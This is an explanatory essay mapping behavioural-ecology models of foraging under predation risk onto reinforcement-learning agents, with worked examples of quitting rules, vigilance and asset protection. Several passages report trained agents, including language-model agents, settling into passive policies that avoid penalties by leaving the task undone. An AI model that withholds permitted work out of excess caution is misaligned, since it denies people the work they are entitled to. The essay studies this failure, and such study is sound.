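# Optimal foraging under predation risk as a model of overcautious learning agents

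## What do a foraging animal and a trained agent have in common?

A marmot in an alpine meadow lives in a burrow and feeds outside it. If it never comes out, it starves, but if it does come out, a predator may kill it. Blumstein uses this animal in *Fourteen Security Lessons from Antipredator Behavior* to introduce the starvation–predation trade-off. The marmot can't eliminate both risks. The theory of optimal foraging under predation risk, a part of behavioural ecology, tries to work out how much danger an animal should accept for how much food, using mathematical models and experiments on fish, birds, rodents and insects.

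People who train software agents with rewards and penalties face a similar problem. An agent earns reward by acting, but its actions sometimes fail, and some agents end up hardly acting at all. The ecological theory offers a way to tell when such inaction is sensible and when it is a mistake.

### Foraging theory, without predators and with them

Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, divides a foraging model into three parts: a decision, a currency and a set of constraints. The decision is whatever the animal controls, the currency is the quantity that a good decision maximises, and the constraints are the limits the animal works within. For a bird slowly stripping a bush of berries, the decision is how long to stay. The currency, in the classic version, is the long-term average rate of energy intake. The constraints include that the bird cannot look for a new bush while it is eating from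 this one, and that berries come more slowly as the bush empties. The bird does best by leaving when its rate of gain in this bush has dropped to the average rate for the whole habitat, so it should stay longer when the next bush is further away.

Such models have a mixed record. Stephens and the ecologist John Krebs reviewed 125 studies and found only 11 clear quantitative fits, although about 64% of the studies did not set out to test quantitative predictions. The qualitative predictions did much better. In almost every case studied, animals stay longer in a food patch when travel between patches takes longer, and they fairly reliably prefer the prey that yields the most energy per unit of handling time. Stephens concludes only that animals tend to choose options that give more food in less time, and concedes that strict rate maximising leaves out the threat of predation.

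Leaving predation out of a foraging model is a serious omission. Suppose one feeding site yields 10 units of food an hour with a 2% hourly chance of death, while another yields 8 units with a 0.2% chance (the numbers are invented). An animal that maximises energy intake always picks the first site, where it has about a 37% chance of surviving 50 hours of feeding, against about 90% at the second. Energy intake is the wrong quantity to maximise because an animal that is killed loses all its later meals and young. *Behavioral decisions made under the risk of predation* (Lima and Dill, 1990) points out that a missed meal may matter very little over a lifetime, whereas an animal cannot recover from a fatal attack.

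Lima and Dill's review did much to bring predators into the study of feeding. Biologists already knew that predation had shaped the evolution of bodies, including camouflage and armour. The review collected evidence that individual animals also assess danger during their own lives, sometimes minute by minute, and give up food to reduce it. In one experiment, Nonacs and Dill offered ant colonies two sugar solutions, and the ants fed mainly from the richer one. The experimenters then placed a larger, predatory ant at the richer solution. When the two solutions were close in strength, the colonies moved to the weaker, safer one and worked faster to keep their intake roughly constant. When the safe solution was too weak for that to work, they fed from the richer one and risked losing workers.

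Fish and birds make similar adjustments. Hungry sticklebacks attack the dense part of a swarm of water fleas, where they eat quickly but probably have less attention for predators. Half-fed sticklebacks attack the sparser parts. Juncos, small North American songbirds, start feeding in the risky half-light of early morning only if cover is close or their energy is dangerously low.

Lima and Dill describe a range of options for an animal, from maximising energy while ignoring predators to minimising danger by not feeding. An animal can choose either extreme, but both are bad for it, and the best behaviour lies somewhere between. Most of the evidence in their review shows that animals feed less in exposed places when danger is greater. Whether they strike the right balance is harder to show, because that requires a quantitative model, and Lima and Dill leave open how animals measure danger.

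Four terms do most of the work in this theory.

Hazard, written μ, is the probability per unit time that a predator kills the animal or, for a trained agent, that the episode ends in failure. Lima and Dill write it as μ = αd, where α is the rate at which predator and prey encounter each other and d is the chance that an encounter is fatal. If μ stays constant, the probability of death over T hours of exposure is 1 − e^(−μT). With one encounter every ten hours and a 5% chance of death in each, μ is 0.005 per hour, and 40 hours of exposure carry about an 18% chance of death. An animal can lower α by feeding when predators are less active, d by staying near cover, and T by making shorter trips. Modellers often treat μ as a fixed property of a habitat. Lima and Dill object because a watchful animal has a lower μ than a careless one in the same spot.

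A refuge, such as the burrow, is a place or activity with little or no hazard and usually little or no gain. Energy reserves are stored energy, such as fat. The animal starves when they reach zero, so a refuge without food is safe only for a while. Reproductive value is the number of offspring an animal can still expect. An animal that dies loses all of it, so by the asset-protection principle, an animal with higher reproductive value should accept less danger.

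### The marmot as a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, usually a computer program, by trial and error. A marmot's day can serve as an example task. At each step, the agent observes a state (in the burrow or out, fat or thin, dawn or noon) and chooses an action, such as staying put, emerging or eating. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy.

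An episode is one run through the task. It ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which it receives no more reward. Finishing a game, crashing a drone and, for a marmot, being caught by a fox all lead to terminal states. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Natural selection determines the marmot's currency, while a human designer usually writes the agent's reward and can write it badly.

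Designers usually count later rewards for less than early ones. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99 as an example. With this factor, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that could run forever, and it favours agents that collect rewards sooner. It can also be interpreted in terms of survival, which is the firmest link between foraging and reinforcement learning.

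Suppose the agent does not discount at all, but after every step there is a probability μ that the episode terminates. The agent collects r₀ for certain. It collects r₁ only if it survives one step, which has probability 1 − μ, and r₂ only if it survives two, with probability (1 − μ)². Its expected return is

r₀ + (1 − μ)r₁ + (1 − μ)²r₂ + (1 − μ)³r₃ + …

If an animal has a probability μ of dying at each step, its expected total reward is the discounted sum with γ = 1 − μ. A 1% chance of termination per step therefore gives every policy the same value as a discount factor of 0.99, although termination ends the episode and discounting only reduces the weight of later rewards. An agent that receives a reward of 1 per step under that hazard has an expected return of 1/μ, or 100.

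Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, derive the same link in continuous time, following a 1998 paper by Sozou. They write the hazard as a rate λ and get γ = e^(−λ), which is nearly 1 − λ when λ is small. Like Sozou, they also consider an agent that does not know the hazard. If its uncertainty about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), which falls far more slowly at long delays than with a known hazard. The chance of surviving 100 steps is under 1% if the hazard is known to be 0.05 per step, but about 17% if the hazard is uncertain with a mean of 0.05. The chance is higher under uncertainty because the hazard might be well below 0.05, and these low values account for most of the chance of surviving that long. An agent that treats its average estimate of the hazard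 as exact will therefore value the far future too little.

A single γ doesn't fit the marmot's situation, because it corresponds to a hazard that is the same whatever the agent does, and the hazard is lower in a burrow. At μ = 0.01, an agent that spends twenty steps in the open has an 82% chance of surviving to collect whatever comes next. If it spends ten of those steps in a perfectly safe burrow instead, the chance is 90%. Hiding therefore helps when termination is real, but a fixed discount factor reduces the value of future rewards by the same proportion per step in the burrow and out of it. A model of the forager's choice needs a hazard that depends on the state and the action.

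With that in place, the main terms pair off like this.

| Foraging animal | Trained agent |
|---|---|
| Food | Reward |
| Death | Termination of the episode in failure |
| Hazard μ | Chance of such a termination per step |
| Refuge | Inaction, or a safe activity that earns little |
| Metabolism | A cost per step |
| Reproductive value | Expected return from the current state |

The link between hazard and discounting is algebraic. The other pairings are analogies, and how well they hold depends on the task. Metabolism is probably the first to check, because every animal burns energy while it hides, but waiting lowers an agent's return only if the task or its designer makes it do so.

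### Two meanings of "risk"

Both literatures use "risk" to mean either hazard, the chance of death or termination, or variance risk, the unpredictability of a payoff. Stephens illustrates variance risk with two food sources that each give 10 joules a minute on average, one with a standard deviation of 10 joules and the other with a standard deviation of 1,000. A model that maximises the average rate predicts no preference between them. But Caraco and colleagues found that yellow-eyed juncos with enough food to maintain their weight preferred the steady option, while juncos running an energy deficit preferred the variable one.

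One explanation is that the birds minimise the chance of getting less food than they need. Say a bird expects 10 units of food and needs 12 to get through the night. If its intake follows a bell curve, it falls short about 98% of the time with a steady source (a standard deviation of 1) and about 66% of the time with a variable one (a standard deviation of 5). If it needs only 8 units, the steady source is much better, with a 2% chance of a shortfall against 34%. This explanation doesn't involve predators. When Lima and Dill mention "risk sensitivity", they take the risk to be that of starvation, which adds to the confusion.

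Variance risk and hazard can occur separately. A feeder inside the burrow that is full on some days and empty on others has variance risk but no hazard. A meadow where the grass is steady but a fox hunts has only hazard. For a trained agent, though, hazard produces variance in the *return*. An agent that earns 1 per step with a 1% chance of termination at each step has an expected return of 100 and a standard deviation of nearly 100, because some episodes end almost at once and others run for several hundred steps. A training method that penalizes variable returns will therefore tend to discourage hazard, along with harmless variation that an agent trained to maximize average return would ignore.

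### What counts as too much caution

Caution is excessive when the agent gives up more reward than the danger justifies, judged by a stated objective. A marmot that spends the afternoon underground may be too cautious if the objective is to gain weight by autumn, but right if the objective is to live until spring. An animal that overrates the danger is not necessarily too cautious either. Blumstein cites models in which an animal with imperfect information does best to overestimate predation risk by a modest amount. The overestimate must stay modest because an animal certain that it would die outside would never leave to feed, and would starve. Some apparent overcaution is therefore good policy under ignorance.

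The most extreme case is the passive degenerate policy, which avoids losses by doing little or nothing and leaves the intended task undone. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents on tasks such as system administration and customer service, with penalties for actions that broke a rule. When they kept the penalty but removed the reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every training run. They call this the inaction trap. A passive policy can still produce output. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model trained with several penalties, including ones for repetition and lack of variety, that together outweighed the positive rewards. The model began echoing its prompt and other familiar text, even though one of the penalties was for echoing.

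Excess caution of this kind has three possible sources. The agent's experience may have led it to overestimate the hazard or underestimate the rewards outside the refuge. It may be training on a risk-averse objective, which gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average would. Or the reward function may make staying put the highest-scoring choice, even for an agent with accurate beliefs and no aversion to risk.

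These can look identical from the outside. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained under a limit on safety violations. As the researchers tightened the limit, the agent failed less often but also did less. At the strictest setting, 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and settled into not moving. They attribute this to heavy penalties early in training, which would make it a case of distorted experience. That is plausible, but tightening the limit also changed what the training required of the agent, so the result does not isolate the effect of early experience. Li and Shi's penalty-only agents are easier to diagnose. They had nothing to gain from the task and could be penalized for acting, so doing nothing was their best available policy, and correcting their beliefs would not have made them move.

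## How much extra food should justify a given danger?

An animal is too cautious when it gives up more food than avoiding the danger is worth, so ecologists need to work out how much food would justify a given danger. The two are hard to compare because a feeding animal gains kilojoules per hour, while an encounter with a predator leaves it either alive or dead. Nonacs and Blumstein (2010), in *Predation Risk and Behavioral Life History*, call this the common currency problem.

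To compare food with danger, the ecologist Joel Brown converted both into fitness (roughly, the number of offspring an animal can expect to leave), then converted the result back into food.

### Brown's quitting rule

A gerbil digging seeds out of a patch of sand finds them more slowly as fewer remain. Its fitness is p·F, where p is the probability that it survives this bout of foraging and F is the number of offspring it will leave if it does. F depends on how much energy, e, the gerbil has stored, and the slope ∂F/∂e is the number of extra offspring it gets from one more kilojoule.

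Suppose the gerbil stays a little longer, for a time dt. If it harvests f kilojoules per hour and burns C, it stores an extra (f − C)dt, which is worth p(∂F/∂e)(f − C)dt in offspring. Against that, a predator kills it with probability μdt, at a cost of μpF dt. It also loses time that it could have spent on something else, such as looking for a mate or feeding in another patch. If an hour of that other activity would add φ offspring to its fitness, the loss is φdt. The gerbil should stay while the gain is larger than the two losses together and leave when they are equal. Dividing everything by p(∂F/∂e) gives the harvest rate at which it should quit:

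f = C + μF/(∂F/∂e) + φ/(p·∂F/∂e)

All the terms are now in kilojoules per hour. The first is the metabolic cost, the second is the predation cost and the last is the missed opportunity cost, which can be negative. If the gerbil's only alternative is to sit in a burrow, it burns energy there too, so only the extra energy that digging takes should count against digging.

In the predation cost, F/(∂F/∂e) is the value of the animal's whole future measured in food. If a gerbil has F = 10 and ∂F/∂e = 0.02 per kilojoule, its future is worth 10/0.02 = 500 kJ. If μ is 0.001 per hour, it loses a thousandth of that per hour on average, so the predation cost is 0.5 kJ per hour. Hunger might raise ∂F/∂e to 0.1 per kilojoule. The same future would then be worth only 100 kJ, and the predation cost would fall to 0.1 kJ per hour, even though the predator is just as dangerous. An animal can increase F by accumulating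 assets, which raises the predation cost.

Suppose the first gerbil also has a metabolic cost of 2 kJ per hour and a missed opportunity cost of 0.5 kJ per hour. It should leave the patch when its harvest rate drops to 3 kJ per hour. In an otherwise identical patch with no predators, it should stay until the rate drops to 2.5. An observer who knew only about metabolism and missed opportunities would see it leave food that seems worth taking, and might call it timid.

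The conversion is simpler for a trained agent because gains and losses are already measured in reward. Let V be the return the agent can still expect if the episode continues. Ignoring discounting, one step that earns r and carries hazard μ is better than one step in a refuge that earns nothing if r is greater than μV. With V = 50 and μ = 0.01, the agent should take the risky step only if it earns more than 0.5. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces agents that follow this rule.

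### Deaths per unit of food

Nobody can measure F or ∂F/∂e directly in a live animal. A simpler rule that requires neither is that an animal should feed where μ/f, the number of deaths per unit of food, is lowest.

Suppose a young fish must gather E kilojoules before it is big enough to breed, and loses nothing by reaching that size late. In a patch that yields f kilojoules per hour, this takes E/f hours. If the fish's risk of being killed there is μ per hour, its chance of surviving that long is exp(−μE/f), which is highest in the patch with the lowest μ/f.

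Suppose one patch yields 2 kJ per hour with a hazard of 0.001 per hour, and a richer patch yields 5 kJ per hour with a hazard of 0.004. The poorer patch is better because the fish risks 0.0005 deaths per kilojoule there, compared with 0.0008 in the richer one. If the fish needs 1,000 kJ, it spends 500 hours in the poorer patch and has a 61% chance of surviving. In the richer patch it would finish in 200 hours but have only a 45% chance. Since the richer patch is four times as deadly per hour, it becomes the better choice only when it yields more than four times as much food, or over 8 kJ per hour.

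The answer is sensitive to what one counts as food. If the fish burns 1 kJ per hour wherever it feeds, its net gains are 1 and 4 kJ per hour, and the two patches tie at 0.001 deaths per kilojoule. Anyone who forgot about metabolism would think a fish in the richer patch reckless. (Gross intake is the right measure if the fish has a fixed daily requirement and spends the rest of the day in a refuge, provided it burns about the same amount either way.)

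The μ/f rule is a special case of Brown's, in which the fish's task fixes the value of its future. The two rules can seem to conflict if that value is wrong. Using gross yields and the gerbil's value of 500 kJ, the fish's expected loss to predation is 0.5 kJ per hour in the poorer patch and 2 in the richer one. That leaves 1.5 and 3, so Brown's rule favors the richer patch. But one more kilojoule improves this fish's chance of reaching breeding size by only about 0.05%, the risk it would have run to collect that kilojoule in the poorer patch. Its future is therefore worth 1/0.0005, or 2,000 kJ. At that value, the net gain is zero in the poorer patch and −3 kJ per hour in the richer one, so both rules favor the poorer patch.

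James Gilliam derived the rule in a doctoral dissertation using optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing actions over time. With growth rate in place of food, the rule holds for juveniles in populations near equilibrium. It does not hold for adults, or for animals in populations that are growing or shrinking. Delay is a disadvantage in a growing population because offspring born early make up a larger share of it than offspring born late. If each hour of delay reduces the final payoff by a fraction δ, the quantity to minimise becomes (μ + δ)/f. In the example with gross yields of 2 and 5, the richer, deadlier patch is better when δ exceeds 0.001.

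A discount factor does the same thing to a trained agent. Suppose an agent is rewarded only when it finishes a task and discounts by γ = 0.99 per step, so that δ is about 0.01. Given the same two patches, with time measured in steps instead of hours, it should pick the deadlier one, because (μ + δ)/f is about 0.0028 there and 0.0055 in the safer patch. If the designer wants the agent to finish the task no matter how long it takes, this agent is too bold. In theory, then, discounting reduces excess caution in tasks like this.

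Railsback and Harvey, who study how fish select habitat, note that theorists derived the rule for specific conditions, but other ecologists then used it in more general models.

Houston, McNamara and Hutchinson (1993) set out more systematically when such rules hold, in *General Results concerning the Trade-Off between Gaining Energy and Avoiding Predation*. In their first case, the animal must reach a fixed state, such as a certain size, and its fitness depends on when it gets there. Under baseline conditions, it should minimise mortality per unit of gain, which is the μ/f rule again. In the second case, the animal must survive to a fixed time, such as nightfall or the end of winter, and its fitness depends on its state at that time. Under baseline conditions, it should then behave in the same way throughout, a result they call the risk-spreading theorem.

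Spreading risk helps because feeding faster usually brings disproportionately more danger. Say a bird's hazard is 0.001 times the square of its feeding rate, and it needs to average 2 units of food an hour over ten hours. If it feeds steadily at 2, its hazard is 0.004 throughout and it has a 96.1% chance of surviving the day. If it feeds at 1 for five hours and at 3 for the other five, it eats the same amount, but the fast hours add more danger than the slow hours remove, so its average hazard rises to 0.005 and its chance of survival drops to 95.1%.

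Real animals do not feed at a constant rate, and Houston and colleagues use the baseline to work out why. They add complications such as unpredictable food, a food supply that may end early, and predation risk that depends on the animal's state. Several of these give an animal reason to eat less as time goes on. For example, if the food may run out before evening, it makes sense to eat more in the morning and less later. An observer could easily mistake this for a loss of appetite or growing timidity.

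### Vigilance as partial hiding

So far the animal has either fed in a patch or left it. It can also stay and spend part of its time looking around, which makes it safer and slows its feeding. Brown, Laundré and Gurung (1999), in *The Ecology of Fear*, write the hazard as

μ = m/(k + bu)

where u is the proportion of time the animal is vigilant, from 0 to 1. The rate at which it encounters predators is m. The quantity 1/k is how lethal an encounter is to an animal that never looks up, and b is how much vigilance helps. Brown and colleagues had mule deer and mountain lions in mind. A deer usually doesn't know whether a lion is nearby, so it needs some baseline level of apprehension even when it has seen nothing.

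An animal that is vigilant for a proportion u of its time feeds at the rate (1 − u)f. It should raise u until the food it gives up by looking around a little more is worth as much as the danger it avoids. In the notation used above, that gives

u* = √[mF / (b·f·∂F/∂e)] − k/b

Suppose F/(∂F/∂e) is 500 kJ, f is 5 kJ per hour, k is 1, b is 4 and m is 0.01 per hour. Then u* is 0.25, so the deer does best by looking up a quarter of the time. If it does, it harvests 3.75 kJ per hour at a predation cost of 2.5 kJ per hour. If it never looked up, its harvest and its predation cost would both be 5 kJ per hour, so it would gain nothing by feeding.

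The formula can yield values below 0 or above 1, which no animal can adopt. If the value is below 0, the animal should never look up, and with these numbers that happens when m is under 0.0025. If the value is 1 or above, the animal should be vigilant all the time, which happens once m reaches 0.0625, about six times the encounter rate in the example. Brown and colleagues state both limits, and the upper one means that complete inactivity is the best behaviour for some combinations of danger and food.

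However, the formula only covers an animal that stays in the patch. A fully vigilant deer eats nothing and still faces some hazard, so if it has a perfectly safe refuge, it should go there before it reaches full vigilance. With the numbers above, and ignoring differences in metabolism, the refuge becomes the better option when m passes about 0.016, where the best level of vigilance in the patch is still only 0.375. We would therefore expect full-time vigilance mainly in animals that have no safe refuge.

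The optimal level of vigilance, u*, is highest when the effectiveness of vigilance, b, is intermediate. Looking around wastes time if it hardly helps, and a quick glance is enough if it helps enormously. With the other numbers fixed, u* rises from 0 when b is 0.5 to 0.25 when b is 4, then falls to 0.09 when b is 100. An animal that rarely looks up therefore does not necessarily feel safe.

### Finding out what animals charge

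Experimenters cannot measure F and ∂F/∂e, so they use behaviour to estimate how much extra food offsets a given danger. They vary food and danger together and look for where the animal treats a dangerous option and a safe one as equally good. Ecologists call this a behavioural titration.

One version uses the giving-up density, the amount of food left in a patch when the forager abandons it. The experimenter mixes a known quantity of seeds into a tray of sand, lets the animals forage, and weighs the seeds that remain. Because harvest rates fall as seeds get scarcer, this weight indicates the harvest rate at which the animal quit. Suppose a gerbil harvests 2 kJ per hour for every gram of seed still in the tray. The gerbil described earlier leaves 1.5 grams in the dangerous tray, where it quits at 3 kJ per hour, and 1.25 grams in the safe tray, where it quits at 2.5 kJ per hour. If the trays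 differ only in danger, the extra 0.25 grams left in the dangerous tray corresponds to a predation cost of 0.5 kJ per hour.

Nonacs and Blumstein describe an experiment with two species of desert gerbil. When owls were present, both species left far more seed in trays in the open than in protected ones. The smaller species, *Gerbillus allenbyi*, needed twice as much food in the risky trays as *G. pyramidum* did to harvest the same number of seeds.

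Brown and Kotler (2004) review many such measurements in *Hazardous duty pay and the foraging cost of predation*. The title compares the predation cost to the extra wages people receive for dangerous work. Predation can be a forager's largest cost, greater than the energy it burns, and seemingly small changes in habitat can greatly change it. Brown and Kotler also argue that a titration is often a better guide to danger than a count of the animals predators kill. A place can be so dangerous that no animal feeds there, so predators kill nothing there.

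Sometimes no rate of food delivery is high enough to justify the danger. *Axes of fear for stream fish* reports a titration in a natural stream, where researchers delivered food to young salmonids at various depths and distances from cover and recorded the delivery rate at which the fish gave up. The fish refused to feed in water 20 centimetres deep or less, even at extreme delivery rates. Brown's rule predicts this refusal when a fish would have to eat faster than it can to offset the predation risk, though the refusal looks irrational if one considers only food.

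Giving-up densities show roughly how much extra food animals require to feed where there is danger, but not whether that amount is correct. To test that, researchers have to measure the hazard and the feeding rate separately and predict the animal's choice in advance.

Gilliam and Douglas Fraser tested the μ/f rule in 1987 with young creek chub, a North American minnow. In an artificial stream, the fish could choose between feeding areas that differed in the density of worms in the sediment and in the number of adult creek chub, which eat the young. Under the rule, if one area kills fish three times as fast as another, they should move there only if it feeds them more than three times as fast. A fish that maximised its intake would switch as soon as the dangerous area had more food, and one that minimised danger would never switch. The μ/f rule successfully predicted the fish's choices.

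Vytenis Gotceitas tested the same rule against intake maximisation in young bluegill sunfish. The fish hunted damselfly nymphs in two patches of artificial plants, with 100, 250 or 500 stems per square metre, and Gotceitas independently measured feeding rates and mortality at each density. Without a predator, the bluegill preferred the patch that gave the most food per hour. With a largemouth bass present, they switched to the patch with the lowest ratio of mortality to feeding rate (μ/f). Fifteen minutes after exposure to the bass, their preferences were between the two. This last result is the most relevant to excess caution. If the bass had really gone, the fish were still giving up food for safety they no longer needed, but they may have had no way to be sure of that.

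Both experiments used juvenile fish, the kind of animal for which Gilliam derived the rule, so they tested it under favourable conditions and provide little evidence about adults.

Mark Abrahams and Lawrence Dill used a different method with guppies in 1989. As Nonacs and Blumstein describe the experiment, a group of fish could use two separate feeders in an aquarium. With no predator, the fish spread out so that all of them ate at about the same rate. When the experimenters associated one feeder with a predator, some of the fish moved to the safe feeder, which left more food for each fish that stayed. The resulting difference in food per fish is an estimate of how much extra food makes up for the danger.

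As a made-up example, suppose two feeders each supply 36 food items a minute to a group of 12 fish. Without a predator, six fish gather at each feeder and get six items each. If a predator scares all but three fish away from one feeder, those three get 12 items each and the nine at the safe feeder get four, so the fish accept the danger for eight extra items a minute. The group should therefore split evenly again if the experimenters add 48 items a minute to the dangerous feeder, which is eight for each of six fish. Abrahams and Dill ran a second experiment to see how much extra food would bring the guppies back.

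Only female guppies accepted more danger in return for more food. Males would not go to the risky feeder even when it was 17 times as rewarding as the other. Nonacs and Blumstein think the likely reason is that a female's reproductive success depends closely on how much she eats, while a male's depends more on access to females. In Brown's formula, ∂F/∂e is then close to zero for a male, and dividing by it makes the predation cost very large. If food does almost nothing for a male's reproduction, he is right to avoid a predator even when there is plenty of food beside it, however fearful he looks.

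One weakness of the method is that it treats the extra food needed to offset a danger as a fixed quantity that an experimenter can measure once and apply in other conditions. A fish at the risky feeder is probably safer with five companions than with two, since the predator can catch only one at a time, so the extra food needed should fall as the others return. Moody, Houston and McNamara used models of such choices to criticise earlier work on the energy equivalent of risk. In their models, richer feeding patches draw more animals to the dangerous side if current conditions do not alter the animals' future expectations, but fewer if the conditions persist indefinitely, presumably because an animal that can expect plenty of food in the future has more to lose by dying now.

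## Why should an agent with more to lose take fewer risks?

In Brown's quitting rule, the predation cost is the hazard multiplied by the value of the animal's whole future, measured in food. Two marmots feeding in the same meadow near the same fox should therefore behave differently if one has better prospects. The mathematician Colin Clark generalized this in *Antipredator behavior and the asset-protection principle* (1994). He argued that an animal should become more averse to danger as it builds up assets, such as size or fat, that raise the number of offspring it can expect. He also argued that it should generally accept more danger late in the feeding season than early on. These two predictions can conflict, because an animal late in the season has usually built up assets too.

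Brown's rule takes the value of the future as given, but that value depends on what the animal does next. A small fish with a good summer ahead has a valuable future only if it feeds sensibly from then on. So a modeller needs to know the best choices for all later days to find the best choice today.

### Working backwards

Dynamic programming gets around this by starting with the last decision, which has no later choices to depend on.

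Suppose an animal either forages or hides at each step. Foraging adds 1 to its asset, x, and carries a 0.01 chance of death. Hiding leaves x unchanged and carries no risk. At the end of the season, a survivor receives a payoff of x (for example, x offspring) and a dead animal gets nothing.

With one step left and x = 50, hiding yields 50 and foraging yields 0.99 × 51 = 50.49 on average, so the animal should forage and its position is worth 50.49. By the same calculation, a position with x = 51 is worth 51.48. With two steps left and x = 50, an animal that hides reaches the last step in a position worth 50.49. If it forages, it has a 0.99 chance of reaching a position worth 51.48, which averages 50.97, so it should forage here too. Repeating this calculation back to the start of the season gives the best action for every combination of asset and time, which is a policy in the reinforcement-learning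 sense. It also gives V, the payoff the animal can expect if it acts optimally from then on. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate V from experience, whereas the ecologist calculates it from known hazards and gains.

Four years before Clark, Ludwig and Rowe (1990), in *Life-History Strategies for Energy Gain and Predator Avoidance Under Time Constraints*, did the calculation in continuous time. Their animal chooses between two habitats and reproduces at a fixed date, and heavier animals have more offspring. In a habitat with hazard μ and growth rate g, an animal of weight w survives a short time dt with probability 1 − μdt and gains g·dt in weight. Its expected payoff at time t is therefore

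V(w, t) = (1 − μdt) · V(w + g·dt, t + dt)

When dt is very small, the choice of habitat affects the right-hand side only through (g·V′ − μV)dt, where V′ is the extra payoff the animal can expect from one more unit of weight. The animal should pick the habitat where g·V′ − μV is highest.

Ludwig and Rowe's animals receive nothing until the final date. If an animal or an agent also collects an immediate reward at rate r, the quantity to maximise becomes r + g·V′ − μV. When it compares a dangerous option with a safer one, it should accept the extra hazard Δμ only if

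Δr + Δg·V′ > Δμ·V

where Δr is the extra immediate reward and Δg the extra growth in the asset. Without the immediate reward, dividing both sides by V′ turns this into the comparison that Brown makes in units of food.

The asset-protection principle follows from this inequality. As an animal builds up assets, V rises. V′ usually stays the same or falls, because an extra gram helps a big fish no more than it helps a small one, and often less. The expected loss from a given hazard therefore grows, while the benefit of accepting it does not.

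### An animal that stops at 99

Now give the foraging animal a long season. If it takes one more foraging step and then hides for good, it can expect 0.99(x + 1). If it hides from now on, it gets x. The extra step pays only while

0.99(x + 1) > x

which is true when x is below 99. The asset never shrinks, so once a step has stopped being worthwhile, no later step will be worthwhile either. The animal should forage until x reaches 99, then hide for the rest of the season, however long that is.

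| Stops foraging at | Chance of getting there alive | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 50 | 61% | 30.3 |
| 70 | 49% | 34.6 |
| 99 | 37% | 36.6 |
| 150 | 22% | 33.2 |
| 200 | 13% | 26.8 |

An animal that stops at 70 is too cautious by the standard of expected payoff, but it gives up only about 5% of that payoff and has a much better chance of living, whereas one that stops at 10 gives up 75%. The losses differ so much because, as Ludwig and Rowe point out, the loss near an optimum grows with the square of the distance from it, so behaviour has to be far from the optimum before the payoff falls noticeably. Moderate excess caution may therefore be common because it reduces the payoff so little that natural selection and training have little to correct.

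The decision rule gives nearly the same stopping point. With V = x, V′ = 1, Δg = 1 and Δμ = 0.01, the animal should forage while x is below 100. Křivan and Vrkoč (2000) derive this threshold in *Patch Choice under Predation Hazard*. If fitness is proportional to the asset, the animal should switch to the safer place when the asset reaches the difference in growth rates divided by the difference in hazards, here 1/0.01. The result is 100 instead of 99 because their animal feeds continuously, while the animal in the example loses its entire last unit if it dies collecting it.

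If the hazard doubles to 0.02, the stopping point drops to 49. The chance of reaching it alive is again 37%, so the greater danger roughly halves the size of the survivors and hardly changes how many animals die. Similarly, in Ludwig and Rowe's model, making one habitat more dangerous leaves animals throughout the population smaller, but predators do not necessarily kill more of them, because fewer animals go there.

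The same reasoning gives the highest one-off risk of death that an animal should accept for a given gain. *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain during dieting*, which presents a model of fat storage, calculates this risk for a gain of ten units of reserves as 1 − V(x)/V(x + 10). If the payoff V(x) equals x, an animal with 90 units should accept up to a 10% chance of death to gain ten more, an animal with 10 units should accept up to 50%, and an animal with none should accept almost any risk.

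So far, survival has had no value in itself. Suppose that a survivor receives x plus a fixed amount B, perhaps because it can breed again next year. Another step is then worth taking only while 0.99(x + 1 + B) > x + B, so the animal stops when x reaches 99 − B. With B = 60, it stops at 39. If B is 99 or more, an animal that starts with nothing gains nothing by foraging at all that season. This is true even though its beliefs are accurate, it has no aversion to variance, and food is within reach at a hazard of only 1%.

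Asset protection can make animals more alike over time. Given enough time, an animal that starts at 20 and one that starts at 80 will both stop foraging at 99 if they live, though the poorer one spends longer in danger. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, a review of why some animals are consistently bolder than others, describes this catching up but points out that it doesn't always happen, because everyday risks may bring gains that are small compared with the initial differences. In a season of ten steps, for example, an animal that starts at 50 forages throughout and reaches 60 at most, while one that starts at 150 hides throughout, so the difference in boldness persists.

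### How much time is left

In the basic example, the timing of foraging doesn't matter because waiting brings no penalty or reward. If the season has 500 steps, the animal can take its 99 foraging steps at the start, at the end or scattered in between.

This changes if the animal also receives an income of 0.5 for each step it survives, whether it forages or hides. An animal that dies then loses both its asset and its remaining income. Suppose an animal with x = 50 has a single chance to gain one more unit and will hide afterwards. With 120 steps left, it stands to lose 50 + 60 = 110, so it should accept at most a 0.9% chance of death. With 20 steps left, it stands to lose only 50 + 10 = 60 and should accept up to 1.6%. Clark's claim about the late season rests on this reasoning, since an animal with the same assets has less future income to lose later in the season.

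If the animal can forage at any step, this effect delays its foraging until late in the season. Starting from nothing in a season of 200 steps, it does best to hide for the first 141 and forage for the last 59. Even an income of 0.1 per step pushes all the foraging into the last 86. A researcher who watched only the first 100 steps of a trained agent in this task would conclude that it had learned to do nothing, although its policy was optimal.

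A deadline can also make animals bolder late in the season, even without any income, if they are still too small to breed well. Tadpoles in a temporary pond, for instance, have to change into frogs or toads before the water dries up, and those that are larger when they change tend to reproduce better. In Ludwig and Rowe's model, suppose an animal will have one offspring for every gram above 10 grams. It can live in a safe habitat, where it grows 1 gram a week at a hazard of 0.01, or in a rich one, where it grows 3 grams a week at a hazard of 0.05. Just before the deadline, its payoff rises each week by its growth minus the hazard times the offspring it would lose by dying. An animal of 20 grams would have 10 offspring, so the rate is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 in the rich habitat and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 in the safe one, and it should choose the rich habitat. An animal of 80 grams would have 70 offspring, so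 the rates are −0.5 and 0.3, and it should stay safe. The better choice changes from the rich habitat to the safe one at 60 grams.

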